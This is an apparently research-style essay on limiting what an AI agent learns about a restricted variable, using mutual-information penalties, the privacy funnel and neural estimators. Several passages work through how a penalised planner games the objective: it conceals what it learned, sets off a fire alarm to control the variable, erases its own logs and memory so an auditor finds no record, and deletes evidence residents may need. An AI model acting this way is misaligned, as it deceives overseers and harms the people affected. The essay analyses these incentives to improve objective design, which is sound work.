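Suppose the designers have described F, have the right joint distribution, and can compute I(F;o | history) exactly at every step. An optimal planner takes the course of action with the highest expected total of rewards minus penalties. It has no estimation errors to exploit, so anything it does that the designers dislike results from the objective they wrote.

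### Declining, preparing and adding noise

With β equal to 1 and no other task, the energy agent gains 1 − 0.531λ from reading the thermostat, so it does so only if λ is below 1.88. If the thermostat is out of reach, the agent gains 0.531 − λ from looking for people, so any λ above 0.531 stops it from spying on the residents. Between those two values, the agent reads the thermostat if it can and doesn't spy on the residents, as its designers hoped. Above 1.88, it learns nothing.

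A planner can also give up reward early to make its later observations less revealing. Suppose heating and occupancy are drawn afresh every hour, and the agent can see the thermostat only through a camera that also shows the room. Each look then reveals one bit about F. The agent could instead have a meter fitted to the boiler, which reports only the heating and reveals 0.531 bits. With λ at 0.8, the meter reduces the penalty by 0.375 units of reward an hour, so over a day it is worth fitting if the agent gives up less than 9 units of reward to do so.

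Cundy and Ermon's server experiment shows a trained agent finding a plan of this kind. The virtual assistant has ten steps. Connecting through the server that matches its owner's internet address earns 1, and any of the other three earns 0.5. Buying the private connection earns nothing on the step when the assistant buys it, but afterwards every server earns 0.9. The possible totals are easy to work out:

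| Policy | Reward over ten steps | Reward minus penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the matching server | 10 | −3.9 |
| Always the same server | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Best random choice of server, no private connection | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Private connection, then always the same server | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The assistant trained without a penalty used the first policy, leaking 1.38 nats per step, and the one trained with λ = 1 used the last policy, leaking almost nothing. The penalty was close to exact because there were few enough addresses and servers for Cundy and Ermon to compute the information from simple frequencies, and because they gave the training algorithm the true rules of the environment.

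The differentially private agent that leaked more and earned less on this task used a form of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns how much reward each action will lead to. The private form adds noise to those estimates, which makes the agent's choices more random. Cundy and Ermon's agent earned 8.1, the most any agent can earn on this task without leaking. The comparison is a little unfair, as they acknowledge, because the differentially private method protects the reward function the agent learned from and was not designed to hide the owner's address. It still shows that an agent that plans to avoid a leak can do better than one that adds randomness to its behaviour.

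In another experiment, Cundy and Ermon simulated an agent that had no private connection to buy. Each year it decided which households received food assistance, using census records from 5,304 households in Washington, D.C., with race as the sensitive variable. Without a penalty, the agent helped only households below the poverty line. With the penalty, it partly randomised its decisions until they carried no information about race, and the final distribution of incomes changed only moderately.

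Randomising can hide information from an onlooker who doesn't see the coin, but not from a curious agent that tosses the coin itself. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to read the thermostat, it only halves both the expected gain and the expected penalty. To learn less about F from a given reading, it needs noise that enters before the reading arrives, such as from a worse sensor. But for the energy agent, a sensor that is wrong one time in ten reveals 0.602 bits about F for each bit about G, compared with 0.531 for an exact reading. If both cost the same, the agent never picks the worse sensor, because whenever that sensor is worth reading, the exact one is worth more.

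### Training an agent under the constraint

Cundy and Ermon divide the state of the environment into a sensitive part u and the rest, x. Their problem is to

maximise E Σₜ r(xₜ,uₜ,aₜ) subject to I(aₜ;uₜ) < εₜ at every step t,

where a is the action and ε is the permitted leak. Removing u from the agent's inputs would not be enough, since x may contain something correlated with it, as a postcode is with race. They turn the limits into penalties with a Lagrangian,

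min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[total reward] − Σₜ λₜ (I(aₜ;uₜ) − εₜ).

In theory, the outer minimisation raises λₜ if the agent leaks more than εₜ at some step, and lowers it towards zero if the agent leaks less. In the experiments, a few values of λ were instead tried by hand, and the ones that worked best were kept.

The penalty has its own multiplier at each step, and an agent will take advantage of any step that has none. In one test, a delivery company moves its service centre to follow a customer whose starting position depends on a sensitive binary variable. With a heavy penalty on the first step only, the agent first moved the centre in the same direction for both groups, even though this took it away from customers in one group. On the next step, it moved the centre according to the customer's position, which revealed a great deal about the variable. A curious agent penalised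 on only part of its run would have the same reason to wait for the steps without a penalty.

Training needs a gradient, meaning the direction in which to adjust the policy so that the objective improves. For an ordinary reward this is routine, because the reward at each step is a fixed function of the state and the action. The leak at a step is the average of log q(u|a) − log q(u), and both probabilities depend on how the policy behaves in every situation. Cundy and Ermon replace them with a learned predictor p, which gives the gradient

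E[(log p(uₜ|aₜ) − log p(uₜ)) ∇ log q(aₜ,uₜ)].

The last factor is difficult to compute because the policy specifies the probability of an action given both x and u. Finding q(aₜ,uₜ) therefore requires averaging over x, whose distribution depends on all the earlier actions. Cundy and Ermon trace this dependence back to the start of the run. They weight each earlier action by the probability of the next state given that action, divided by that state's probability averaged over the policy's possible actions. Computing these weights requires the environment's transition probabilities, so their method needs a dynamics model. They think this is reasonable where privacy matters enough that someone has built a simulator.

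They left a model-free estimator as an open question, but the model seems avoidable in principle. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment's do not depend on the policy's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient of the logarithm. Averaging over complete runs then gives

∇ log q(aₜ,uₜ) = E[Σₛ ∇ log q(aₛ|xₛ,uₛ) | aₜ,uₜ], summed over steps s up to t.

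A designer can therefore treat log p(uₜ|aₜ) − log p(uₜ) as a penalty on the reward at step t and train the agent as usual, provided that the predictor stays accurate as the policy changes. The estimate may be noisier than one that uses a model. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) had already used sampled runs in this way for a related penalty. The 2024 version of the privacy paper, by Cundy, Ermon and Rishi Desai, adds an estimator for environments with differentiable dynamics and tests the method on high-dimensional tasks.

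Cundy and Ermon's own model-free option is the upper bound for their strongest adversary. This bound is the information that all the actions and non-sensitive states together carry about all the sensitive states. Because it concerns complete runs, it requires no averaging over x, and the transition probabilities drop out.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose minority status influences a bank customer's initial income but has no further effect on whether the customer repays. The first observation of income then contains everything the run will reveal about status. The bound equals I(x₁;u) under every policy that does not use u directly, so penalising it changes nothing. Cundy and Ermon prove that in such cases the bound never rules out the policy that ignores privacy. In a version of the delivery task where the sensitive variable also affects how the customer moves, training against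 the bound lowered it from about 0.45 nats to about 0.35.

If a curious agent observes x but never u, the information that all its observations and actions carry about u is I(history;F). An acquisition penalty measures exactly this quantity, so here it is more than a bound. An agent that learns everything about F from its first observation, before it has acted, cannot change the penalty through its actions.

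### Hiding something and not knowing it

Cundy and Ermon penalise what an agent's actions reveal to an onlooker, not what the agent believes. *adaPARL* (2023) similarly limits the information between actions and a person's private state, so that an eavesdropper in the cloud learns little. If such a penalty were combined with a curiosity reward, the agent would still earn reward for learning about F and would lose reward only when its behaviour revealed what it had learned. The best policy would be to learn about F and conceal it, the opposite of what an auditor would want.

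The strategies carry over better than the guarantees do. Strouse and colleagues trained an agent, Alice, who knew which of two corners of a grid held a reward, and penalised the information her actions gave about the goal. She walked straight up and turned towards the corner with the reward only when she had to. A second agent, Bob, had to work out the goal by watching her, and he took about 30% longer to reach it than when training had encouraged Alice to reveal it. In a second game, Alice could open either of two doors with a master key that lay on a longer route. She learned to take that route in about half of the training runs with the penalty and in none without it.

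Alice can't keep her secret forever, because reaching the goal reveals it. Curious agents will face similar cases, where a task eventually requires knowing something about F. An exact penalty is then likely to make them delay learning it.

No published experiment appears to have penalised a curious agent's own belief about a specific variable chosen by its designers. The master's thesis *Disentangling representation and policy complexity in reinforcement learning* puts separately weighted penalties on what an agent's encoder retains and what its policy uses, but both penalties apply to the whole state.

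Erdemir and colleagues' smartwatch problem comes closest. Their theory assumes that the wearer knows no more than the service provider about what she is doing, which is an odd assumption when the activity is smoking. Both see the same readings, so both hold the same belief at every step. A policy for choosing sensors that keeps the provider's belief about the secret within limits would therefore do the same for an agent that reads the sensors itself. However, their agent tries to determine the useful variable quickly and accurately, and gets no reward for information as such.

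One approach builds the limit into the planning problem by treating every belief that is too confident about the secret as a forbidden state with a very large cost, which gives the planner a reason to avoid any reading that might lead there. In *Active Privacy-utility Trade-off Against a Hypothesis Testing Adversary* (2021), the user instead stops sharing data once the adversary's belief in any secret passes a threshold, but by then the reading that broke the limit has already been shared.

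### Setting F instead of observing it

In the cases so far, the agent does not change F. An agent that can change F has another way to avoid the penalty, and it ends up knowing F exactly.

To see why, split each step in two, as Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, do for robots that gather information. The agent starts with a belief b about F and takes an action a. In the prediction step, it works out what the action does to F:

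bᵃ(f′) = Σ_f P(f′|f,a) b(f).

In the update step, it makes an observation and revises bᵃ by Bayes' rule, reaching a new belief b′. The mutual information between F and the observation covers only the update:

I(F;o | history, a) = H(bᵃ) − E[H(b′)].

Suppose the energy agent believes the house is equally likely to be occupied or empty, and it sets off the fire alarm. Everybody inside leaves, so P(empty|f,a) = 1 whatever f was. The predicted belief bᵃ puts all its probability on an empty house, so the entropy of the agent's belief about F falls from 1 bit to 0. No observation can lower it further, so the penalty is 0 for this step and for every later one while the house stays empty.

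The agent may also have a motive for doing this. With λ at 2, reading the thermostat is worth 1 − 1.062, or −0.062, so the agent ordinarily doesn't read it. Once the house is empty, the thermostat carries no information about whether anybody is there now, so reading it is worth the full bit. The planner will therefore set off the alarm whenever doing so loses less than 1 unit of reward. If F were what the residents want, the corresponding strategy would be to persuade them all to want the same thing.

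Measuring over the whole run does not help. Actions added nothing to the chain rule earlier because F was fixed, but an action that changes F can carry information about its new value. If the agent tossed a coin in each house to decide whether to empty it or bring somebody home, F would vary from house to house, the agent's memory would record the outcome, and I(F;m) would be 1 bit. But an agent that empties every house makes F a constant, so F has zero mutual information with anything, just as the basic facts of human psychology did.

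One remedy is to define F as its value before the agent acts. The fire alarm does not change whether anybody was at home at nine o'clock, and reading the thermostat afterwards still reveals 0.531 bits about that. But this definition makes planning harder. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024), which studies agents that try to discover a system's starting state, proves that the problem does not reduce to the usual kind of planning with a belief-based reward. A belief about the present leaves out some of what the agent knows about the past, so the planner must also track the starting value. The definition also goes out of date because people come and go, and by the evening the residents will care more about who is at home then. Designers could instead restrict information about what occupancy would have been without the agent's interference, but that requires a model of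 the house without the agent.

### Earning reward for becoming uncertain

Another remedy is to penalise the whole drop in the entropy of the agent's belief, H(b) − H(b′), whether it comes from an observation or an action. Emptying the house then adds a penalty of 1 bit, as looking would. But when the agent becomes less certain about F, the penalty is negative, so the agent earns reward.

For a fixed F and an agent that forgets nothing, this hardly matters, because observations can't raise entropy on average. It matters a good deal when the agent can change F. Summed over a run, the drops cancel until only the first and last beliefs are left:

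Σₜ [H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)] = H(b at the start) − H(b at the end).

The energy agent can look for people, use what it finds, and then send the residents a message that may or may not bring them home. If the message leaves the agent once again thinking it equally likely that the house is occupied or empty, the total penalty is zero. An agent that is certain from the start that the house is empty can gain λ just by sending the message. The agent can also recover the penalty by erasing its log and its own memory of having looked, which raises its entropy again. An auditor would then find no record of what the agent saw.

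Lauri and colleagues discuss the same choice of measure for a robot estimating its own position. The robot starts with n bits of uncertainty. A fast movement adds m bits and a slow one adds fewer, h. The sensors then provide k bits of information after either movement. A reward for low entropy sensibly favours the slow movement. Information gain, by their definition, is k bits for both, although their worked example incorrectly gives the fast movement a larger gain. They conclude that low entropy is the better reward for information gathering.

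For a restricted variable, the sign is reversed, which also reverses the incentive. A penalty on the drop in entropy is λ(k − m) for the fast movement and λ(k − h) for the slow one, so the robot moves fast. If m is larger than k, the penalty is negative and increases the robot's reward, even though the robot has observed k bits about the restricted variable. A penalty on information gain is λk for both movements.

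The table gives the total penalty, in bits, under three definitions. The belief about F starts even in every row except the last.

| What the energy agent does | Information gain about present F | Drop in entropy of present F | Information gain about F's starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for people | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empties the house without looking | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empties the house, then reads the heating | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |
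| Looks, then makes occupancy unpredictable | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Knows the house is empty, then makes occupancy unpredictable | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Information gain is the safer basis for the penalty, because its expected value is never negative and the agent can't earn reward by scrambling F. Designers who choose it need another way to discourage the agent from setting F. They could measure each new belief by its KL divergence from a forecast of F that assumes the agent does nothing. If that forecast gives even odds that the house is empty, emptying it adds 1 bit to the penalty. If the forecast is 0.99 for an empty house and the agent makes occupancy an even chance, that adds 2.33 bits, so the penalty discourages scrambling too. However, when the forecast favors one value, the agent can still have an incentive to push F towards that value instead of looking. If the forecast is 0.9 for an empty house,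 making sure it is empty adds 0.152 bits, while looking adds 0.469 on average.

Designers could also penalise influence separately. Viteri and colleagues examine empowerment, a curiosity reward defined as the largest mutual information an agent could create between a sequence of its actions and a later observation. If F replaced the observation, empowerment would be 1 bit for an agent that could either empty the house or bring somebody home. Because empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does, penalising it would encourage the agent to give up its access to the fire alarm but would not make it less willing to use an alarm it still had.

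Even a penalty on information gain can give an agent a reason to destroy evidence. Suppose the smart lock sends the agent its record of comings and goings every night, and the agent cannot refuse it. The record would add a penalty of up to λ for each night's occupancy, so the agent deletes it beforehand if doing so loses little reward. The residents may want that record after a burglary. Yudkowsky hoped for a system that would not want to model the excluded part of the world. A planner that loses reward for knowing F does prefer ignorance, but it will also act on the world to stay ignorant. The incentive disappears if the agent can leave the file unopened without losing reward, so designers should make sure that declining to look always loses less reward than any other way to avoid learning about F.

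## The permitted knowledge that is lost

When G and F are correlated, an exact reading of G always reveals something about F. To limit what the agent learns about F, designers must usually let it learn less about G too. Information theory gives the amount of information about G that is lost for a given reduction in information about F.

### The privacy funnel

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, consider a person who shares data with an analyst in return for a service. The data are correlated with something she wants to keep private, so she first passes them through a random mapping that blurs or merges some of the values. In the energy agent's case, the agent is the analyst, G is the data and F is the private variable. Write T for whatever the agent receives. The best mapping solves

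minimise I(F;T) subject to I(G;T) ≥ r,

where r is the permitted knowledge the designers insist on, and T depends on F only through G. This problem is the privacy funnel. The information bottleneck, an older method for compressing data, has the opposite aim. It looks for a T that keeps little about G and a lot about F:

minimise I(G;T) subject to I(F;T) ≥ c.

There, G might be a photograph and F the name of the object in it. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) represents both problems on one graph, where each possible T is a point with I(G;T) on the horizontal axis and I(F;T) on the vertical axis. The points fill a convex region whose upper edge is the bottleneck and whose lower edge is the funnel.

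The lower edge starts at zero and ends at I(F;G), the leak from an exact reading. Because T depends on F only through G, the chain rule gives

I(G;T) = I(F;T) + I(G;T|F) ≤ I(F;T) + H(G|F).

The leak is therefore at least r − H(G|F). If F is which residents are at home and G is how many are at home, then F determines G, so H(G|F) is zero and every bit the agent learns about G is also a bit about F.

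The funnel is not a convex problem, so a search for the best mapping may find only a local optimum. Makhdoumi and colleagues start from an exact report and repeatedly merge the two reported values whose merger reduces the leak most, as long as I(G;T) stays above r. They tried this on 1994 US census records, releasing age, gender and education while protecting age and income. A version of the algorithm that searches for the largest leak gives a second curve, and the gap between the two curves shows how much more a careless mapping could leak.

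An agent's observations usually contain more than G. A camera image shows the thermostat, the people and the wallpaper. *Bottlenecks CLUB* (Razeghi, Calmon and colleagues, 2022) uses separate variables for the raw data, the useful attribute and the sensitive one, and adds a limit on how much of the raw data the output may retain. The funnel and the bottleneck are special cases of its model.

### Reading the thermostat less often

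For the energy agent, Asoodeh and Calmon's formula for two-valued variables reduces to a straight line, with a smallest possible leak of 0.531 bits about F for each bit about G. The agent achieves this minimum by reading the thermostat exactly on randomly chosen occasions and not at all on the others. Suppose the designers allow an average leak of 0.32 bits. The last two columns give the chance that the agent's best guess is right.

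| What the agent receives | Bits about G | Bits about F | Right about heating | Right about occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that is wrong one time in ten | 0.531 | 0.320 | 90% | 82% |
| Exact reading, 60.3% of the time | 0.603 | 0.320 | 80% | 74% |
| Exact reading, always | 1 | 0.531 | 100% | 90% |

Measured in bits, occasional full disclosure is a better policy than the noisy sensor. The sensor lies on the upper edge of the region, so no other report based only on the heating that provides 0.531 bits about it could reveal more about occupancy. A report that shifts the agent's belief about G slightly leaks up to 0.64 bits about F per bit about G, whereas one that makes the agent certain of G leaks 0.531 bits per bit.

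This policy does less well in the guessing columns. An agent that gets an exact reading 60.3% of the time is wrong about the heating twice as often as one with the noisy sensor. For any device that reads G, each percentage point gained in guessing the heating brings 0.8 points in guessing occupancy, so neither policy is more efficient by this measure. Asoodeh and Calmon note that using mutual information in these problems is justified mainly when the same situation repeats many times independently. That describes an agent looking after thousands of houses better than one looking after a single house. The average also does not show that some houses suffer the full leak.

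### Why a weight gives all or nothing

With β again equal to 1, an agent that gets r bits about G in the least revealing way has an objective of r(1 − 0.531λ). The threshold of λ = 1.88 therefore still applies when the agent can choose how often to read. The agent reads every time if λ is below the threshold and never reads if λ is above it. At the threshold, every value of r scores the same, so no choice of λ makes the agent settle on 0.603 bits.

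Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk found the same difficulty in the information bottleneck in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018). When the label is a function of the input, as in most image classification, the upper edge of the region rises in a straight line to a corner and then runs flat. Every weight strictly between 0 and 1 gives the solution at the corner. Points on the sloping part include trivial solutions that copy the label at random times and otherwise output nothing, much like the agent that reads the thermostat 60% of the time. They also proved that nearly the same problem arises when the label is nearly a function of the input.

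The energy agent's line is straight because its two heating states are equally likely. If the heating is instead on 20% of the time, and occupancy still matches it 90% of the time in either state, the least revealing device sometimes confirms that the heating is off but never that it is on. This is because "off" is the usual state, and learning it reveals less about the residents. The device leaks 0.361 bits about F per bit about G at first, but the rate rises to 0.531 as the agent learns more about G, so the lower edge curves. A penalty with λ between 1.88 and 2.77 now produces partial knowledge, provided such a device exists.

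In general, the agent abstains once λ exceeds 1 divided by the smallest leak per bit that any device can achieve. Designers who don't know that rate can easily set λ on the wrong side of the threshold. The table shows what happens to the original agent as the correlation changes.

| Heating and occupancy agree | λ above which the agent never reads | Bits about G with an average leak of at most 0.32 |
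|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 3.60 | 1 |
| 85% | 2.56 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 1.40 | 0.45 |

With λ at 1.7, an agent reads everything in houses where the two agree 90% of the time and nothing in houses where they agree 95% of the time. Under a budget of 0.32 bits, what the agent learns changes gradually with the rate of agreement.

### Keeping to a budget

A budget fits best when the designers can say how much knowledge of F would do harm, and a weight when they can say how much to penalize each bit, which seems harder for most restricted variables. A theorem by Makhdoumi and colleagues offers some help in setting the budget. For any inference with losses no larger than L, the leak reduces the analyst's expected loss by at most 2√2 L √I(F;T), with the information in nats. An uninformed guess about occupancy is wrong half the time, so the bound is useful only if it is below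 0.5. That requires a leak below 0.045 bits, so a budget of 0.32 is far too large for the bound to be useful.

Training an agent to obey a budget reintroduces the weight as Cundy and Ermon's Lagrange multiplier. If the trade-off is linear, the multiplier would hover around 1.88 while the agent switched between always reading and never reading. The leak might average 0.32 bits over training, but the deployed agent could be at either extreme.

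Kolchinsky and colleagues address this with a different objective, which can reach every point on the edge. Penalising the square of the leak illustrates the idea. The energy agent then maximises r − λ(0.531r)², which gives r = 1.77/λ, so a λ of 2.94 produces the desired 0.603 bits. However, the designers must square the average leak over all houses. If they square the leak of each reading separately, an exact reading is penalised by 0.282λ and a noisy one by 0.102λ, and the agent chooses the noisy sensor for any λ between 2.61 and 5.19. The agent can also reduce such a penalty by splitting one large leak into several small ones.

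The designers could more simply move the coin toss from the agent to the thermostat, which would send its exact reading 60.3% of the time and a blank otherwise. This also satisfies a limit on each reading. The agent could not meet that limit by tossing its own coin, because once it had decided to read exactly, the reading would leak 0.531 bits.

### Learning about G without any leak

For some pairs of variables, the agent can learn about G while learning nothing about F. *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives the condition using a table with one column for each value of G, listing the probabilities of F given that value. A report about G that reveals nothing about F exists exactly when the columns are linearly dependent. This means that two different mixtures of G's values imply the same probabilities for F, so a report can distinguish the mixtures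 without changing anyone's belief about F. Such a report always exists when G has more values than F. It never exists when G has two values and is correlated with F, as with the energy agent's thermostat.

A thermostat with four settings could. With Rassouli and Gündüz's numbers, the settings and their connection with occupancy might be as follows.

| Setting | Share of the time | Chance that somebody is home |
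|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 30% |
| Medium | 1/4 | 80% |
| High | 1/8 | 50% |
| Timer | 1/8 | 40% |

Somebody is home 46.25% of the time overall, and a leak-free report must leave that figure unchanged. One report narrows the setting to "low or medium", with a 67.5% chance of low, which keeps the chance that somebody is home at 0.675 × 30% + 0.325 × 80% = 46.25%. Another narrows it to "low or high" and a third to "medium or timer", each with its own odds. A linear program then finds how often to use each report. The best combination provides 0.915 bits about the setting, calculated from the paper's weights, although the paper prints 0.906.

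An exact reading would provide 1.75 bits and leak 0.128. Removing that leak completely therefore loses 0.835 bits of permitted knowledge, or 6.5 bits about G for each bit about F. In return, the leak is zero by any measure, because the report and the private variable are independent, as *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) points out. Because such a report exists, no finite λ makes the agent abstain altogether.

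Rassouli and Gündüz prove that a leak-free report is impossible if F and G are correlated Gaussian variables and the device sees only G. A device that sees F as well has more freedom, and can produce such a report unless F determines G. For the two original bits, let the device do the following:

- If heating and occupancy disagree, it reports the heating.
- If they agree, it reports the heating one time in nine and otherwise sends a blank.

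Reports of "on" and "off" then each have a 10% chance, whether or not anybody is home. One time in five, the agent learns whether the heating is on, and it learns nothing about occupancy, so the report provides 0.2 bits about G with no leak. But after a blank, heating and occupancy always agree, so if the agent later reads the thermostat, it also learns whether anybody is home. Together, the report and the reading leak 0.8 bits, more than the 0.531 bits from the reading alone.

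Pooling houses can also reduce the leak. Asoodeh and Calmon note that the funnel, unlike the bottleneck, can do better on a batch of independent cases than on each case separately. If the agent learns only whether two houses' heating is in the same state, it gains one bit about the pair of thermostats, and that bit leaks 0.320 bits about the residents. If it learns only whether the number of heated houses among ten is odd or even, it still gains one bit, but the leak falls to 0.008 bits. A linear penalty would not deter it from learning this until λ reached about 120.

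Knowing whether the number of warm houses among ten is odd does not help anyone manage a house's heating. The agent would earn its curiosity reward for useless knowledge that satisfies the formula. Designers can guard against this by rewarding information about the particular house the agent is about to heat, or by relying more on the task reward. Continuous quantities also allow useless knowledge to satisfy the formula. An exact reading of a continuous temperature contains infinitely many bits, most of them in decimal places that do not matter, so a very rare exact reading meets any requirement on I(G;T) with almost no leak. Defining G as the temperature to the nearest degree removes the problem.

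### Ignorance that is good enough

The funnel lets us state the difficulty with Yudkowsky's basement precisely. Let F be the contents of the basement and G everything else in the world. A system that predicts everything else as well as possible must be given all of G. This puts it at the far end of the funnel, where the leak is I(F;G). It then has all the information about the basement that the electricity bill, the smell on the stairs and the owner's shopping reveal, whether or not it has an explicit model of the basement.

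His program that must not learn whether 333 is prime also shows how restrictions can remove permitted knowledge. The designers could forbid the digit-adding test for every number, but the program would lose a useful piece of arithmetic. If they forbid it only for 333, the program loses almost nothing but still has other ways to find the answer. Each new prohibition removes a little more permitted mathematics, and no list of prohibitions is obviously complete. The funnel cannot measure this loss directly, because whether 333 is prime is a fixed fact.

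Yudkowsky seems right to allow a good-enough exclusion. Whether the excluded subject is human minds or distant alien civilisations, the exclusion has a purpose, and some degree of ignorance would serve it. This favours a mutual-information budget over a penalty weight. The four-setting thermostat also suggests that removing the last fraction of a bit may sacrifice the most permitted knowledge. But to set the budget, somebody has to know how detailed a model of people must be before the system can use it to manipulate its programmers.

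The Chinese company Moonshot AI accepted partial ignorance in its language model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights, so that anyone could run and modify it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The training objective had no term that measured or penalized what the model learned about hacking, so the model could still infer attack methods from the permitted material.

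Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skill solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and its predecessor K3 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Skill at finding flaws in software overlaps heavily with skill at writing it, which probably explains much of the remaining improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as K3 with far more training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about attacks. The hacking scores do not show how much permitted coding skill the cuts removed.

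Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim sets a budget based on what other developers have already made available. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Moonshot's model would have exceeded that score without the cuts, but the released version fell below it.

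## Learned critics that estimate information from below

A designer can compute the energy agent's penalty from a table of four probabilities, but a neural agent has no such table. Its internal state m may be a list of several hundred numbers, and I(F;m) depends on the probability of each value of F given each possible state, which the network never computes. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that exact calculation is feasible only for discrete variables or a few families of known distributions.

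Counting how often each state occurs with each value of F does not give a usable estimate. Suppose the designers record the agent's internal state in 10,000 houses, half of them occupied. No two states are identical, so each one occurs with a single value of F. An estimate computed from these frequencies is a full bit, as if the state determined F, even if the state is random noise. Grouping similar states works when the state consists of one or two numbers, but with 300 numbers, splitting each into just two ranges produces 2³⁰⁰ groups.

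The usual remedy is to train a second network, the critic, on examples of m and F, and estimate the information from how well it performs. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) applies one such method to agents with memory, measuring the information between their internal states and beliefs about their surroundings. With unlimited data, each of the four main versions of the method gives a lower bound on the true value. Networks normally use natural logarithms, so the figures below are in nats. The energy agent's exact thermostat reading carries 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, of information about occupancy.

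### Predicting F from the internal state

The Barber–Agakov bound, named after David Barber and Felix Agakov, uses a network that predicts F from m. Start from

I(F;m) = H(F) + E[log p(f|m)].

The true probability p(f|m) is unknown, so replace it with the predictor's output q(f|m) and keep track of the error:

I(F;m) = H(F) + E[log q(f|m)] + E[D(p(f|m)‖q(f|m))].

The last term is the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the predicted ones. It cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. The designers train the predictor on internal states labelled with the true value of F, minimising its cross-entropy, −E[log q(f|m)]. The estimate is H(F) minus that cross-entropy, and it falls below the true mutual information by the size of the dropped term.

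Suppose m stores the thermostat reading. A predictor that assigns probability 0.9 to the matching value of occupancy gives an estimate of 0.368 nats, which is the true value. An underconfident predictor that assigns 0.7 gives 0.252 nats, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.224. At 0.9999 the estimate is −0.228, although mutual information is never negative.

Cundy and Ermon used this kind of estimate for their penalty on actions, but they learned the overall frequencies p(u) of the sensitive variable as well as the predictor p(u|a). Errors in the predictor lower the estimate but errors in the frequencies raise it, so it is a lower bound only if the frequencies are right. The frequencies are easy to get right for a variable with few values, such as race or occupancy. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) notes that the entropy is usually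 unknown for a variable with as many possible values as an image. The bound can still rank different representations, because the missing entropy is the same for all of them.

Designers often drop H(F) from the training objective because they treat it as a constant, which does not affect the gradient. But H(F) is not constant when the agent can change F, for instance by setting off the fire alarm to empty the house. Dropping it then leaves a penalty on the agent's certainty about F. Like a penalty on the drop in entropy, this rewards the agent for making occupancy unpredictable.

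A predictor can also supply an acquisition penalty. After each observation, the designers deduct

λ [log q(f | new history) − log q(f | old history)],

which is λ times the rise in the log-probability of the true value of F. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and the average total is λ times the Barber–Agakov bound on I(F;history), provided the predictor starts from the correct frequencies. The deduction for a single step is not a bound in either direction, since it is the difference between two estimates with separate errors.

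### Scoring true pairs against shuffled ones

The other three methods use a critic that takes a state m and a value f of F and returns a score T(m,f), so they do not need a predictor that outputs probabilities. The critic trains on true pairs, in which the state and the value come from the same house, and shuffled pairs, in which the value comes from another house chosen at random. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the distribution of true pairs, P, from the distribution of shuffled pairs, Q, so m carries more information about F when the two kinds of pairs are easier to tell apart.

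Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan found a formula that turns scores into a bound. Multiply Q by e^T and divide by the average of e^T, so that the probabilities again sum to 1, and call the result R. Then

D(P‖Q) − D(P‖R) = E_P[log R/Q] = E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T].

Since D(P‖R) is never negative, the right-hand side is at most D(P‖Q), which is I(F;m). The estimate is the average score of the true pairs minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the shuffled pairs. The bound falls short of I(F;m) by D(P‖R), which is zero when T equals log[p(f|m)/p(f)] plus any constant.

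Belghazi and colleagues used the formula to build MINE, the mutual information neural estimator. At each step they draw a small batch of true pairs, shuffle the values of F to get mismatched pairs, and adjust the critic to raise the estimate. In a test on Gaussian variables, MINE and an older nearest-neighbour method were both almost exact when each variable was a single number, but MINE was much more accurate when each had twenty dimensions.

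With a finite batch, however, MINE's output is no longer a lower bound. The average of e^T over a few shuffled pairs is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The logarithm falls more for a low average than it rises for an equally high one, so on average MINE subtracts too little and overestimates the information. For the thermostat, the ideal critic gives e^T = 1.8 when heating and occupancy agree and 0.2 when they disagree. With only two shuffled pairs, the average of e^T is 1.8 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 0.2 a quarter of the time. The average logarithm is therefore −0.255 instead of 0, and the mean estimate is 0.623 nats instead of 0.368. An imperfect critic can cause the opposite error at the same time, so Poole and colleagues describe MINE's finite-batch estimates as neither upper nor lower bounds.

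The same logarithm biases the gradients that train the critic. *ML-PWS* (2025), a paper on information in experimental time series, warns that noise in this average can make training unstable when there are too few samples. Belghazi and colleagues reduced the bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient with a running average over many batches. Poole and colleagues proved that the corrected gradients are the gradients of a different quantity that is a lower bound on the mutual information, so designers who use the correction can report that quantity instead.

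The NWJ bound, named after XuanLong Nguyen, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan, removes the logarithm altogether. For any positive x, log x is at most x/e, so

I(F;m) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^T]/e.

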